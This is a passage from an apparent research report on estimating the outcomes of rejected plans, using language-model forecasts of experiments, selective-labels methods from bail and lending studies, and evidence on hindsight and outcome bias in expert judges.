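In one of the environments, the records improved the ranking more than extra reasoning did. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting without records increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 language models with records did better than the strongest without them.

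Forecasts are also cheaper than experiments. Wang and colleagues put the cost of scoring 16 candidates at about $6, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment. When each method chose three of 16 candidates to run, using records from the same environment led to an average reduction of 58% in the gain lost by missing the best candidate.

The method that predicted results most accurately did not always make the best choices. In the environment for speeding up a model's output, Opus 5 with records had about a tenth the average error of a simple nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past experiments. But choosing with the nearest-neighbour method lost less of the possible gain.

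Records from other environments helped too, but less, raising the mean correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 across five environments for training small language models from scratch. They can also mislead. One test changed the settings of Muon, an algorithm that updates a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the target recipe already used Muon, and the real result was a loss of 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 forecast a loss of 0.035.

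In that case only the simpler method went wrong, but records from elsewhere sometimes hurt Opus 5's performance too. In the Marin environment, they made it lose slightly more gain when choosing candidates. In another environment, they improved its ranking of the candidates but made its numerical forecasts less accurate.

A migration log is a less helpful record because it has no runs of the plans to be scored, whereas Wang's test changes came from the same pool of experiments as the records. If the selector always refuses B's plans for hard servers, the same-environment figure of 0.774 is probably too optimistic for those plans.

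### Predicting the run or only the winner

Researchers disagree about what the model should predict. Lee and colleagues argue that an agent choosing between two programs needs to know only which will score higher. Their main target is ForeAgent, in which a language model reads two programs, reasons about how each would train and predicts which will score higher. In earlier tests of this approach, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time.

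A language model computes its prediction of a run from the task and the code, so the prediction can't contain any evidence about the real run that was not already in those inputs. Lee and colleagues prove that predicting the run first can never beat the best possible rule for choosing directly from the same inputs. Mistakes about each stage of the run can also add up, as they do in a simulator.

In their example, a run's log has one entry for success and ten for progress. Program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 succeeds 30% of the time, but the progress entries are positive 10% of the time for program 1 and 90% for program 2. A model that fits a single rate to each program's whole log estimates 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so it always picks program 2, the worse one. Real models are not restricted to one rate per program, so the example proves only that predicting the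 whole log well can conflict with choosing the better program.

Lee and colleagues' own system, ForeCritic, outputs the probability that each program will win. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run, and it picked the winner in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs. But all 26 tasks had appeared in training, and so had many of the programs. When both programs were new, it picked the winner 71.5% of the time. On programs from a different collection, it was right on 70.3% of 182 judgments, compared with 63.7% for a general-purpose model, but the sample is too small to confirm that difference.

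Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model on about 497,000 past runs to predict a program's full terminal output, including error messages, training logs and the score. For 1,700 new programs on tasks the model had trained on, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried. On three tasks left out of training, the match rate fell to 53.3%.

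The model did best when the result was visible in the code. It predicted every syntax error, but was weakest on programs that ran out of time, because that depends on how long training takes.

Predicted output also seems to help an agent choose. Ko and colleagues gave a language model the same four candidate programs with and without their predicted output. When the model compared the programs in pairs to pick a winner, its choice had an average leaderboard percentile of 15.4 with the predicted output and 13.0 without. When it combined the candidates into a new program, the averages were 20.6 and 14.0.

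These results don't contradict Lee's proof, which concerns the best possible rule, not any particular model. The model that chose between Ko's programs had not trained on the 497,000 runs, and the predicted output gave it some of what the smaller model had learned from them. A direct chooser trained on the same runs might do as well or better, but neither team tested its system against the other's. Predicted output does have one clear advantage for an agent repairing a program, because a predicted error message can help it find what to fix, while a prediction that the program will lose does not.

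The right quantity to predict for a rejected plan depends on how the prediction will be used. The probability that the rejected plan would have beaten the chosen one is enough to check whether the selector made a mistake. That probability is a poor reward, because the plan that is likelier to win can still be worse on average. In Lee's example, one candidate always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and otherwise 0. The second wins slightly more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A reward requires a forecast of the value itself. Lee's framework allows for such a forecast, which doesn't require predicting the whole run, but ForeCritic forecasts only winners.

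### Experts and models on published ideas

Both sides of that dispute work with complete programs. Two other studies used short descriptions of research ideas, which are closer to a plan that nobody has yet implemented. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had done better on most of the reported benchmarks. To get a pair right, a model had to choose the better method in both orders of presentation. GPT-4.1 got barely half of 1,585 test pairs right, and 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs.

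The researchers also recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs. The trained system, which could also search earlier papers, was right on 64.4%. Picking the best specialist for each topic after seeing the answers raised the human figure to 60.0%.

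With 45 pairs, these percentages correspond to 22, 29 and 27 correct answers. The trained system clearly did no worse than the experts, but its two-answer lead over the best of them could easily be due to chance. The experts' result is more surprising, since it is no better than a coin toss. Many of them were drawn to mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, and tested it on 869 of the pairs. It picked the higher-scoring idea in 77.1% of them, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training.

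### Outcomes the model may have read

A forecast made after the event is a fair test only if the forecaster doesn't know the result, and a language model's training text may include the paper that reports it. If a model remembers the outcomes of 40% of the test pairs and is right on 60% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 76%, but it will be right on only 60% of new plans. This leakage always makes a test overstate accuracy on rejected plans, because they have no outcomes to remember.

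To reduce the chance that the model had already seen the results, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system could search only papers from before that date. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training and test sets, but in their main test they did not separate the two sets by date. Qwen3's original training data could therefore have included some of the results. Mule and colleagues removed names and results from the descriptions, which should make it harder for the model to recall them.

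The researchers also built a test from fields outside language processing, using results reported in 2024 or later. The model that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7% there, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model could no longer rely on remembered results. But the fields were also new to the trained model, and this test included pairs with very small differences, which the main test had left out, so these scores aren't enough to tell how much of the drop was due to leakage.

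Bansal's and Wang's studies both avoid the most direct form of leakage because the researchers ran the experiments themselves, so no earlier text contains the results. Bansal's may still have a weaker form, because its tasks come from old public competitions and people have written at length about what worked in them. No such literature exists for an operator's private servers, but an operator who tests a forecaster on last year's migrations has to make sure that the model can't see the incident reports.

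### Results that nobody published

The other bias comes from what researchers choose to publish. Suppose they test 100 new ideas and 30 beat the existing method. If they publish 27 of the successes and 3 of the failures, a forecaster that always predicts that the new idea will win would be right on 90% of the published comparisons but only 30% of all 100. Leaderboards have the same bias, because few people submit methods that did badly.

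Rejected plans may resemble unpublished ideas more than published ones, and a forecaster trained on papers would then overrate them. The studies offer some evidence on this. Wen's trained system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, so it was not simply favouring newer ideas. It did rely on other features of the descriptions, since it was right 80.6% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised of the two and 62.0% of the time otherwise. In Mule's study, most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

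Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas from an earlier project in which researchers had implemented every idea, whether or not it worked. None of the results had been made public. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and each took about 103 hours of expert work to test. Comparing each idea with its baseline gave 33 usable pairs, and the system got 21 of them (63.6%) right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. This test is the closest of these to the operator's problem, but it is too small to establish that the system beats chance.

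### Forecasts outside machine learning

Randomised experiments in social science also let researchers compare forecasts with real results. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which language models simulated the participants in such experiments. The predicted effects correlated substantially with the measured ones but were systematically too large.

For an operator, who has to start from the forecast, the forecasts that Bansal and colleagues studied were also too large. The real change was on average only 62 to 80% of the forecast change, although the low slopes they found might seem to show that the forecasts were too small.

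Results from other sciences are less encouraging or less relevant. In a neuroscience test that Wen and colleagues describe, the model had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered findings. They consider this easy, since even a small trained model was right more than 80% of the time. An operator forecasting a plan's result also has no finished abstract to recognise. SciPredict, a 2026 benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, is closer to a real forecast. Wang and colleagues report that models tested on it were limited both in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

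## Natural experiments and what happened to rejected plans later

Natural experiments provide real results for some plans that could easily have been rejected. A plan may run only because a lenient selector happened to get the case, or because its score fell just above a cut-off. Its result is then some evidence of how similar plans that were rejected would have done. A language model can forecast any plan's result, but its forecast contains no evidence from running that plan.

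### What two selectors reveal

Suppose an operator has two selectors, and a lottery assigns each migration to one of them. Proposer B submits a plan for every migration, and the selector either approves it or uses A's plan instead. The lenient selector approves 60% of B's plans, and 70% of those succeed. The strict selector approves 40%, and 80% of those succeed.

As a share of all cases, the lenient selector's approvals produce 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 successes and the strict selector's produce 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the lenient selector approves everything that the strict one would, plus another 20% of plans, those extra plans account for the whole difference. Their success rate is

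(0.42 − 0.32) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 50%

The operator now knows the average outcome of the plans that the lenient selector would approve and the strict one would reject. Nobody can identify the individual plans, because any plan the lenient selector approved might also have passed the strict one.

The same calculation gives the success rate of the fallback, A's plan. If it succeeds in 45% of the cases where the strict selector uses it and 55% of those where the lenient selector does, its success rate on the migrations in between is (0.27 − 0.22)/0.20, or 25%. B's plan is therefore 25 percentage points better on these migrations. Lenders and bail judges can't do this second calculation, because refusing a loan or bail leaves no other result to record.

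The calculation depends first on the lottery giving both selectors the same mix of cases. Suppose the scheduler sends the easier migrations to the lenient selector, whose approvals would have succeeded only 65% of the time on the strict selector's cases. The correct figure for the plans in between is then (0.39 − 0.32)/0.20, or 35%. A 5-point error in one success rate becomes a 15-point error in the answer because the formula divides by the small gap between the approval rates. With a gap of 5 points instead of 20, the same imbalance would shift the answer by 60 points.

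It also depends on the lenient selector approving every plan the strict one would, which economists call monotonicity. Approving more plans overall isn't enough, because one selector may prefer phased plans and the other fast ones. Suppose both would approve the same 30% of plans, the lenient selector alone would approve another 30%, and the strict selector alone another 10%. The approval rates are still 60% and 40%, and the formula still gives 50%. But the plans that only the lenient selector would approve could have a success rate anywhere from 40% to 67%, depending on the success rate of the plans that only the strict selector would approve.

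The selector must also affect the result only through the choice of plan. If the lenient selector stays to supervise the cutover, some of the extra successes come from the supervision.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that an assumption has been violated. If only half of the lenient selector's approvals had succeeded, for example, it would give (0.30 − 0.32)/0.20, or −10%. A plausible result doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

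### Contraction and the bail studies

Courts often assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation to compare an algorithm with human judges through a method called contraction. Contraction starts with the most lenient judge's cases, because they include the most observed outcomes. The algorithm ranks the defendants this judge released by predicted risk, and the researcher removes the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The outcomes of the remaining defendants are all known, so the researcher can count the failures and compare them with the stricter judge's.

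For the operator, suppose the lenient selector handled 1,000 migrations and approved B's plan in 600, of which 420 succeeded. An algorithm removes the 200 approved plans it scores lowest, 90 of which had succeeded. That leaves 330 successes among 400 plans, a success rate of 82.5%, compared with the strict selector's 80% at the same approval rate. The 2.5-point difference favors the algorithm, but with 1,000 cases per selector its standard error is about 2.8 points. The operator would need roughly ten times as many cases to be confident that the algorithm is better.

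Contraction works even if the lenient selector relied on facts that were never logged, such as a defendant's manner in court. But its result is exact only for a combined rule, in which the lenient selector approves plans first and the algorithm then removes some of them. It tests the algorithm alone only if the algorithm would also reject everything the lenient selector rejected. The method can't evaluate a rule that approves more plans than the most lenient selector does. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

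Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also used differences between judges to study bail decisions. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, their use of contraction showed that algorithms can beat some judges at reducing reoffending. One of their policy simulations for New York City suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These figures depend on more assumptions than contraction does, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, and there is no data on what those people would have done if released.

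Later bail research tests whether people improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so leniency alone doesn't count for or against a judge. They find that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and that most of them make overrides no better than random ones. Ashesh Rambachan's study of New York City judges, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, uses a different measure. He estimates that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from the defendant's characteristics. The two figures are compatible because the 20% is a minimum and covers judges' decisions in general, not only overrides.

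Engineers who choose migration plans may judge risk better than bail judges do, for instance because they usually learn how their approved plans turned out. Still, the bail results are a reason not to assume that an estimator is wrong whenever it disagrees with whoever chose the plan.

### From the plans in between to all plans

The operator might want the success rate of all B's plans, including the 40% that the lenient selector rejects. The lenient selector's record shows that at least 42% of all B's plans would succeed and at least 18% would fail, so the overall rate lies between 42% and 82%. The strict selector's record gives a range of 32% to 92%, which doesn't narrow this further.

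A careless selector can lower the upper limit further. Suppose a third selector approves half of B's plans and only half of those succeed. At least 25% of all plans must then be failures, so the limit drops from 0.82 to 0.75. This reasoning requires the lottery but not the subset assumption. It is the simplest case of the ranges that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* derives for outcomes with two or more categories.

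The same paper proves when an exact answer is possible. With two selectors, its formula reduces to the one above, (0.42 − 0.32)/0.20, but the 50% now describes all of B's plans instead of only those in between. This requires the extra leniency to be unrelated to quality, so a hidden feature that raises a plan's chance of success must not systematically widen or narrow the gap between the two selectors' chances of approving it. A sensible lenient selector breaks this condition by approving the best of the plans that the strict one refuses. The paper calls the conditions for an exact answer "overly strong".

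Another approach is to extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. If that judge received cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the rate for all defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* calls this judge "supremely lenient" and estimates the overall misconduct rate from how release and misconduct rates vary across real judges. It does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would.

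The result depends on how far the extrapolation has to go. The success rate among approved plans falls from 80% at a 40% approval rate to 70% at a 60% approval rate. A straight line through these points reaches 50% when the selector approves everything. The line could equally be drawn through successes as a share of all cases, which rise from 32% to 42%, and it would then reach 62%. If the most lenient selector had approved 95% of plans, the rejected 5% could change the answer by at most 5 points, whichever line the operator used.

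One could also assume that experts are right when they agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in a missing outcome as a failure when several decision-makers would consistently reject the case. This is reasonable for a plan that names the wrong database. But if all the decision-makers share a prejudice, the method records it as if it were an observed outcome.

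| Assumption about the 40% that the lenient selector rejects | Their success rate | Success rate of all B's plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| No better than the plans in between | 0 to 50% | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| All would fail | 0% | 0.42 |
| Extra leniency is unrelated to quality | 20% | 0.50 |
| As good as the plans in between | 50% | 0.62 |

Some decisions can be made without knowing the missing outcomes exactly. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups when some outcomes are missing. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they test whether the algorithm in use could be one of the best available for some possible values of the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate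 for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes were. They have to assume that selection depended only on recorded facts to locate the best available trade-offs exactly, and hidden confounders violate that assumption.

Similarly, the operator's switch from "always use A" to "B on routine migrations, A on hard ones" is an improvement no matter how B would do on hard migrations.

### Scores just above and below a cut-off

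Suppose a panel scores each of B's plans out of 100, and the operator runs those that score at least 70 and uses A's plan otherwise. A plan with 71 points is probably much like one with 69, so which of them runs is almost arbitrary. Economists call a comparison of cases just above and just below such a cut-off a regression discontinuity design. Researchers often use it to study grants, where a funder ranks proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out.

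Suppose 200 of B's plans scored from 70 to just under 72 and were carried out, and 76% of those migrations succeeded. Another 200 scored from 68 to just under 70, so A's plans ran instead, and 66% succeeded. Part of this difference of 10 percentage points may arise because easier jobs get higher scores. If success rises by 1.5 percentage points for each point of score on both sides of the cut-off, the 2-point gap between the middles of the groups explains 3 percentage points. B's plans are then 7 percentage points better than A's at the cut-off.

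The standard error is about 4.5 points, so this evidence is weak. The operator could include more plans by using scores from 60 to 80, but the answer would then depend more on whether success rises in a straight line with score. The comparison also requires that panel members not fine-tune scores around the line. If a member can raise a favored plan from 69 to 70, the plans just above the line will be the ones that members favored. An unusual number of scores at exactly 70 would be a warning sign.

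When proposers compete, there may be no fixed cut-off, because the selector runs the plan with the top score. The operator can then look at jobs where A and B had the top two scores, less than a point apart. Which plan ran on those jobs was close to chance, so the success rates of the narrow winners can be compared in the same way.

A rejected research project may also go ahead with other funding. Suppose a funded project produces five papers on average, and a researcher without the project writes two. If 60% of the projects just below the funding cutoff find other funding, the rejected researchers average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 papers. Comparing researchers just above and just below the cutoff then shows a gain of only 1.2 papers, although the project itself adds three. The funder's decision changed whether the project ran in only 40% of cases, so dividing 1.2 by 0.4 gives the correct figure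 of three. The uncorrected figure measures the effect of the funder's approval, which is smaller than the effect of the project.

### Lenders' estimates for refused applicants

Lenders use the term *reject inference* for guessing how refused applicants would have repaid. A credit model that learns only from approved borrowers can go wrong in two ways, which *Reject Inference and Sample Selection* illustrates with 8,000 simulated applicants. First, approved applicants are safer on recorded facts, so the model learns from few risky ones. Second, approved applicants differ from refused ones with the same recorded facts. In the simulation, unrecorded factors that made approval more likely also made default more likely, with a correlation of 0.6. Approved borrowers therefore defaulted more often than applicants in general at every level of the recorded risk factor, and a model that learned from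 them would overestimate the risk of refused applicants.

If loan officers had good private information, the error would go the other way, and refused applicants would look safer than they are. The same thing happened in the example of undocumented dependencies, where a skilled selector made the bold plan look better than it was. The direction of the error depends on whether the selector's unrecorded reasons were good.

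The common remedies replace the missing outcomes with an assumption. Suppose 10% of approved borrowers default. The lender can assume that refused applicants with similar credit scores would have defaulted at the same rate, multiply that rate by a factor such as two because loan officers presumably had reasons to refuse them, or count every refused applicant as a default. The lender can't tell from its own records which assumption is right.

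A lender can test these remedies by approving nearly everyone for a while. Suppose it approves 1,000 applicants and later identifies the 700 whom its usual rule would have approved. Of these, 70 (10%) default, as do 90 (30%) of the other 300. Applying the 10% rate to the 300 predicts only 30 defaults, and doubling it predicts 60. Tripling the rate gives the correct number for this lender, but might not after a recession, when different people apply.

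A migration operator would rarely risk approving nearly every plan, because a bad plan can take down a whole service, whereas a bad lending decision loses at most one loan.

### Rejected plans that run later

Sometimes the result of a rejected plan becomes known later. A sister company may carry out the plan on similar servers, or the same operator may revive it a year later. A refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere, and the repayments then appear in a credit bureau's records.

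These results are real, but whoever revives the plans has usually selected them. Suppose a sister company runs 20 of 100 rejected plans, and 15 succeed. Their success rate is 75%, but the rate for all 100 could be anything from 15% to 95%. It is probably below 75% if the sister company picked the plans it liked best. It could be above 75% if the plans went to a company desperate enough to try anything.

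The plan may also have changed, since a proposer that learns why the selector refused it will often fix the weakness before submitting it elsewhere. The result then applies to the revised version. Even an unchanged plan can turn out differently if the new team is more experienced or the servers are newer. The operator should keep the original text and record what the second team did differently.

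The reason for the rejection also matters. If the operator turned a plan down because the budget had run out or the company had banned all changes in December, the refusal is weak evidence about the plan's quality. If such a plan is carried out later, its result is a better guide to other plans rejected for the same reason than to plans an engineer rejected as dangerous.

Operators can also use late results to check estimators. An operator that saved a simulator's or language model's score for each plan when rejecting it can compare those scores with the late results. Over many jobs, the comparison shows whether the estimator tends to score too high on the kinds of rejected plan that someone later revives.

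### Plans that the operator can score exactly

An operator can score some plans without carrying them out. Suppose a proposer suggests buying $10,000 of a widely traded share on Monday and selling it on Friday. If the price rises from $100 to $103, the plan would have earned $300 before fees. The operator can calculate this even if it rejected the plan, because a purchase of that size would barely have moved the price.

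The general condition is that the result depends only on the plan and on events that would have happened anyway. The result of plan a is then Y(a) = f(a, e), where e stands for the events and f is a known formula. Once the operator knows e, they can calculate Y(a) for every plan, including plans that every selector rejected. They don't need the other methods, which are for cases where those outcomes are missing.

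The condition fails when a plan is big enough to change events. A large order for a thinly traded share pushes the price up during the purchase and down during the sale. If the average purchase price becomes $101 and the average sale price $102, the real gain is about 1%, but the recorded prices imply 3%. This error makes large plans look better than they are, and it grows with their size.

Parts of a migration plan also meet the condition. Suppose B proposed 40 servers and the operator ran A's plan with 50. Recorded demand exceeded the capacity of 40 servers in 3 of the month's 720 hours, so B's plan would have been overloaded for those 3 hours. But if A's plan had used only 35 servers, it would have turned some users away and the log might not show how many, so the operator couldn't tell when 40 servers would have been too few. Whether the cutover itself would have worked can't be calculated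 with a formula, because it depends on how the staff and servers respond to the plan.

The operator must also have the plan in writing before the events happen. A trading rule written after the prices are known can fit them perfectly and still lose money the following month.

### Plans that every selector rejected

Comparing selectors gives results only for plans on which they disagree, and comparing plans on either side of a cut-off gives results only for plans that scored near it. Both are most useful for deciding whether to raise or lower the standard slightly. If the plans that only the more lenient of two selectors would approve succeed 50% of the time, and the operator needs 60% to break even, the lenient selector should become stricter. Neither comparison can be used to judge a proposal that no selector would approve, perhaps because it is unlike anything they have seen.

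The operator's hard migrations are such a case. No selector has ever used B's plan on one, so comparing selectors can't narrow the range of 0.72 to 0.92 for "always use B". The results from routine migrations don't help either, because the intermediate plans there are still routine plans. A sister company that uses B on hard servers would provide relevant evidence only to the extent that its servers resemble the operator's.

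Competition between proposers makes the problem worse. A bail judge can release nearly every defendant, but a selector who runs one of eight plans must reject the other seven. Even if one selector favours B and picks its plan 20% of the time, the range for B's overall success rate is 0.80 wide, hardly narrower than the 0.875 when all eight proposers are picked equally often.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows why a sensible selector may leave such gaps permanently. In the model, all cases look alike, a success earns 1 − c, a failure costs c, and a rejection earns nothing. If a failed migration costs four times as much as a successful one earns, then c is 0.8 and the selector breaks even at a success rate of 80%. The selector doesn't know the true rate and sees results only from approved cases.

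Wei proves that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best rule is to approve until the results look bad enough and then stop. The rule is more lenient at first, because an early result can improve many later decisions, and gets stricter as the record grows. But a selector who stops approving gets no more results. If B's true success rate on hard migrations were 90%, it would still have a 1% chance of failing on the first two, and a selector who gave up at that point would never discover the mistake. If rewards count equally however late they come, and the selector wants the best long-run average, Wei finds that the best rule gives every case some chance of approval, whatever the record.

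## Experts who judge rejected plans afterwards

After a migration, the operator can give experts the file and ask how B's plan would have done. Experts can judge any plan, including B's plans for hard servers, which no selector has ever approved. Unlike the selector, they also know whether A's plan succeeded. That result is evidence about B's plan, but knowing it also makes people overestimate how predictable it was. The two effects can push an estimate in opposite directions.

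### What one plan's result reveals about another

Suppose half of all hard servers have a hidden fault. A's plan succeeds on 80% of the sound servers and 20% of the faulty ones, and B's succeeds on 50% and 10%. Overall, A succeeds on 50% of hard migrations and B on 30%, as in the earlier example.

If A's plan fails, the chance that the server had the fault rises from 50% to 80%. B's plan has a 50% chance of working without the fault and a 10% chance with it, so an expert should lower the estimate for B's plan from 30% to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If A's plan succeeds, the estimate for B's plan should rise to 42%. A's failure normally lowers the estimate for B because a hard job is hard for both proposers.

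Fischhoff and Beyth give a simpler case of the same reasoning. Someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, an observer should raise the estimated chance of drawing blue, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Changing one's mind after seeing a result is therefore not in itself a mistake.

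Because A's plan fails half the time, the two estimates for B (18% and 42%) average 30%, the same as the estimate before the result. The operator can check a panel by comparing its average estimates before and after the results over many jobs, which should match. The check can't detect a panel that overreacts equally in both directions, for example by giving B 5% after A's failures and 55% after A's successes.

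The average also depends on which jobs the panel reviews, and many companies hold reviews only after something goes wrong. A panel that judged every job correctly but saw only A's failures would give B an average of 18%. An operator who took that as B's general success rate on hard servers would underrate B.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the founding experiments from 1975. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

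Students who didn't know the result of a conflict between the British and the Gurkas gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A Gurka victory got 21.3% from students who didn't know the result and 38.4% from those who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each, and in all 24 cases students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

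Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkas had won. An expert who rereads A's plan after a failure may give great weight to a warning that looked minor when the selector read it.

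Some of the increase could be legitimate learning, as in the urn. Fischhoff points out that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a single historical event. His next two experiments avoid this problem by treating the answers of uninformed students as correct. In one, 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than uninformed students had, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, and their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high. Asking experts to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to help much.

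Later attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this success and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. One of the teams behind the failures concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability. But psychologists have studied hindsight bias in more than 800 papers, so the failures more likely mean that its size varies than that it doesn't exist.

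### How A's result affects the judgment of B

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and their results. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good.

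In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated his decision 7.5 on average if he had won and −6.5 if he had got nothing. The gamble was worth $240 on average in both versions, so the decision was equally good.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found outcome bias. It is unclear whether experts are less prone to it. Senior doctors have shown less outcome bias than junior doctors, but that may be either because they have learned to allow for luck or because they are slower to revise a first judgment.

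None of these ratings was an estimate of how a rejected option would have turned out, so the size of the effect on rejected plans is unknown, but its likely direction is easier to work out. When A's plan fails, choosing it looks like a mistake, which makes it seem that B's plan would have worked. The failure also exposes the flaws in A's plan, while any flaws in B's stay hidden because nobody ran it. An expert might then raise the estimate for B's plan from 30% to 50%, when the correct figure is 18%. When A's plan succeeds, the choice looks wise and the expert may lower the estimate for B's plan, although it should rise to 42%.

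If the operator rewarded proposers based on such estimates, B would earn the most on jobs where A had failed, which are the jobs where B's plan was least likely to work.

### Judges who don't know the result

People can't ignore a result when asked to, so the operator has to keep it from the judges. Someone outside the panel can prepare a file containing both plans, unlabelled, and only the facts available when the selector chose. Neither the result nor the selector's preference can then influence the judges. But they also lose the legitimate evidence in the result, so the best estimate they can give for B is 30% on every hard job.

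The file can include later facts that don't depend on which plan ran, such as how much traffic the servers received that month. Other facts would reveal the result. If the team found a hidden fault because plan A's cutover crashed, a judge who reads about the fault can guess that A ran and crashed.

A better way to keep the evidence is to ask for conditional estimates before the migration starts. Each judge writes down the chance that B's plan would succeed if A's fails, and the chance that it would succeed if A's succeeds. Once A's result is known, the operator uses the matching estimate. The judges can then use everything they know about what the two plans have in common without having seen the result.

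The operator needs these estimates in writing because people misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

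The operator can also compare the judges' written estimates for A's plans with real results. A judge who gives an 80% chance of success to plans that succeed 60% of the time is too optimistic, and the operator can correct for that. The correction may not hold for B's plans on hard servers, because the judge has had no feedback on plans like those.

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. If each judge is typically 20 points off and the errors are unrelated, the average of five is typically about 9 points off. But if all five know that A's plan failed, and this adds 11 points to each estimate, averaging doesn't remove those 11 points. Judges should therefore write their estimates before they discuss the case, and none of them should know the result.

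Hiding the results from experts doesn't make them good forecasters. In Wen and colleagues' study, specialists compared research methods without knowing the results and did no better than chance.

### Rewarding judges when there is no outcome

Forecasters usually try harder and answer more honestly when their pay depends on their accuracy. A rejected plan has no result to compare a forecast with, so its judges can't be paid this way. Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such questions. Two panels work without contact, and each judge's reward depends on how well they predict the other panel's answer.

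Suppose a judge gives an estimate x, the median of the other panel is m, and the judge's reward is −(x − m)². The judge maximizes their expected reward by reporting the value they expect m to have. If they think the other panel is careful and has the same file, their best guess of m is their own best estimate of the truth, so they do best by reporting it.

This fails when a judge knows something that the others don't. Suppose a judge gives B's plan a 5% chance of success after noticing that it names the wrong database. If they expect the other panel to miss the mistake and answer 60%, they earn more by answering 60% too. The method therefore discourages judges from reporting the most valuable observations, those that few people would make.

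The method also rewards shared errors. If both panels know that A's plan failed and both overrate B as a result, they will agree and receive full rewards. If only one panel knows about the failure, its members are likely to overestimate how much the other panel could foresee, as in Fischhoff's third experiment. The problem is worse when the judges are language models, because two panels of copies of one model would agree closely even where the model was wrong.

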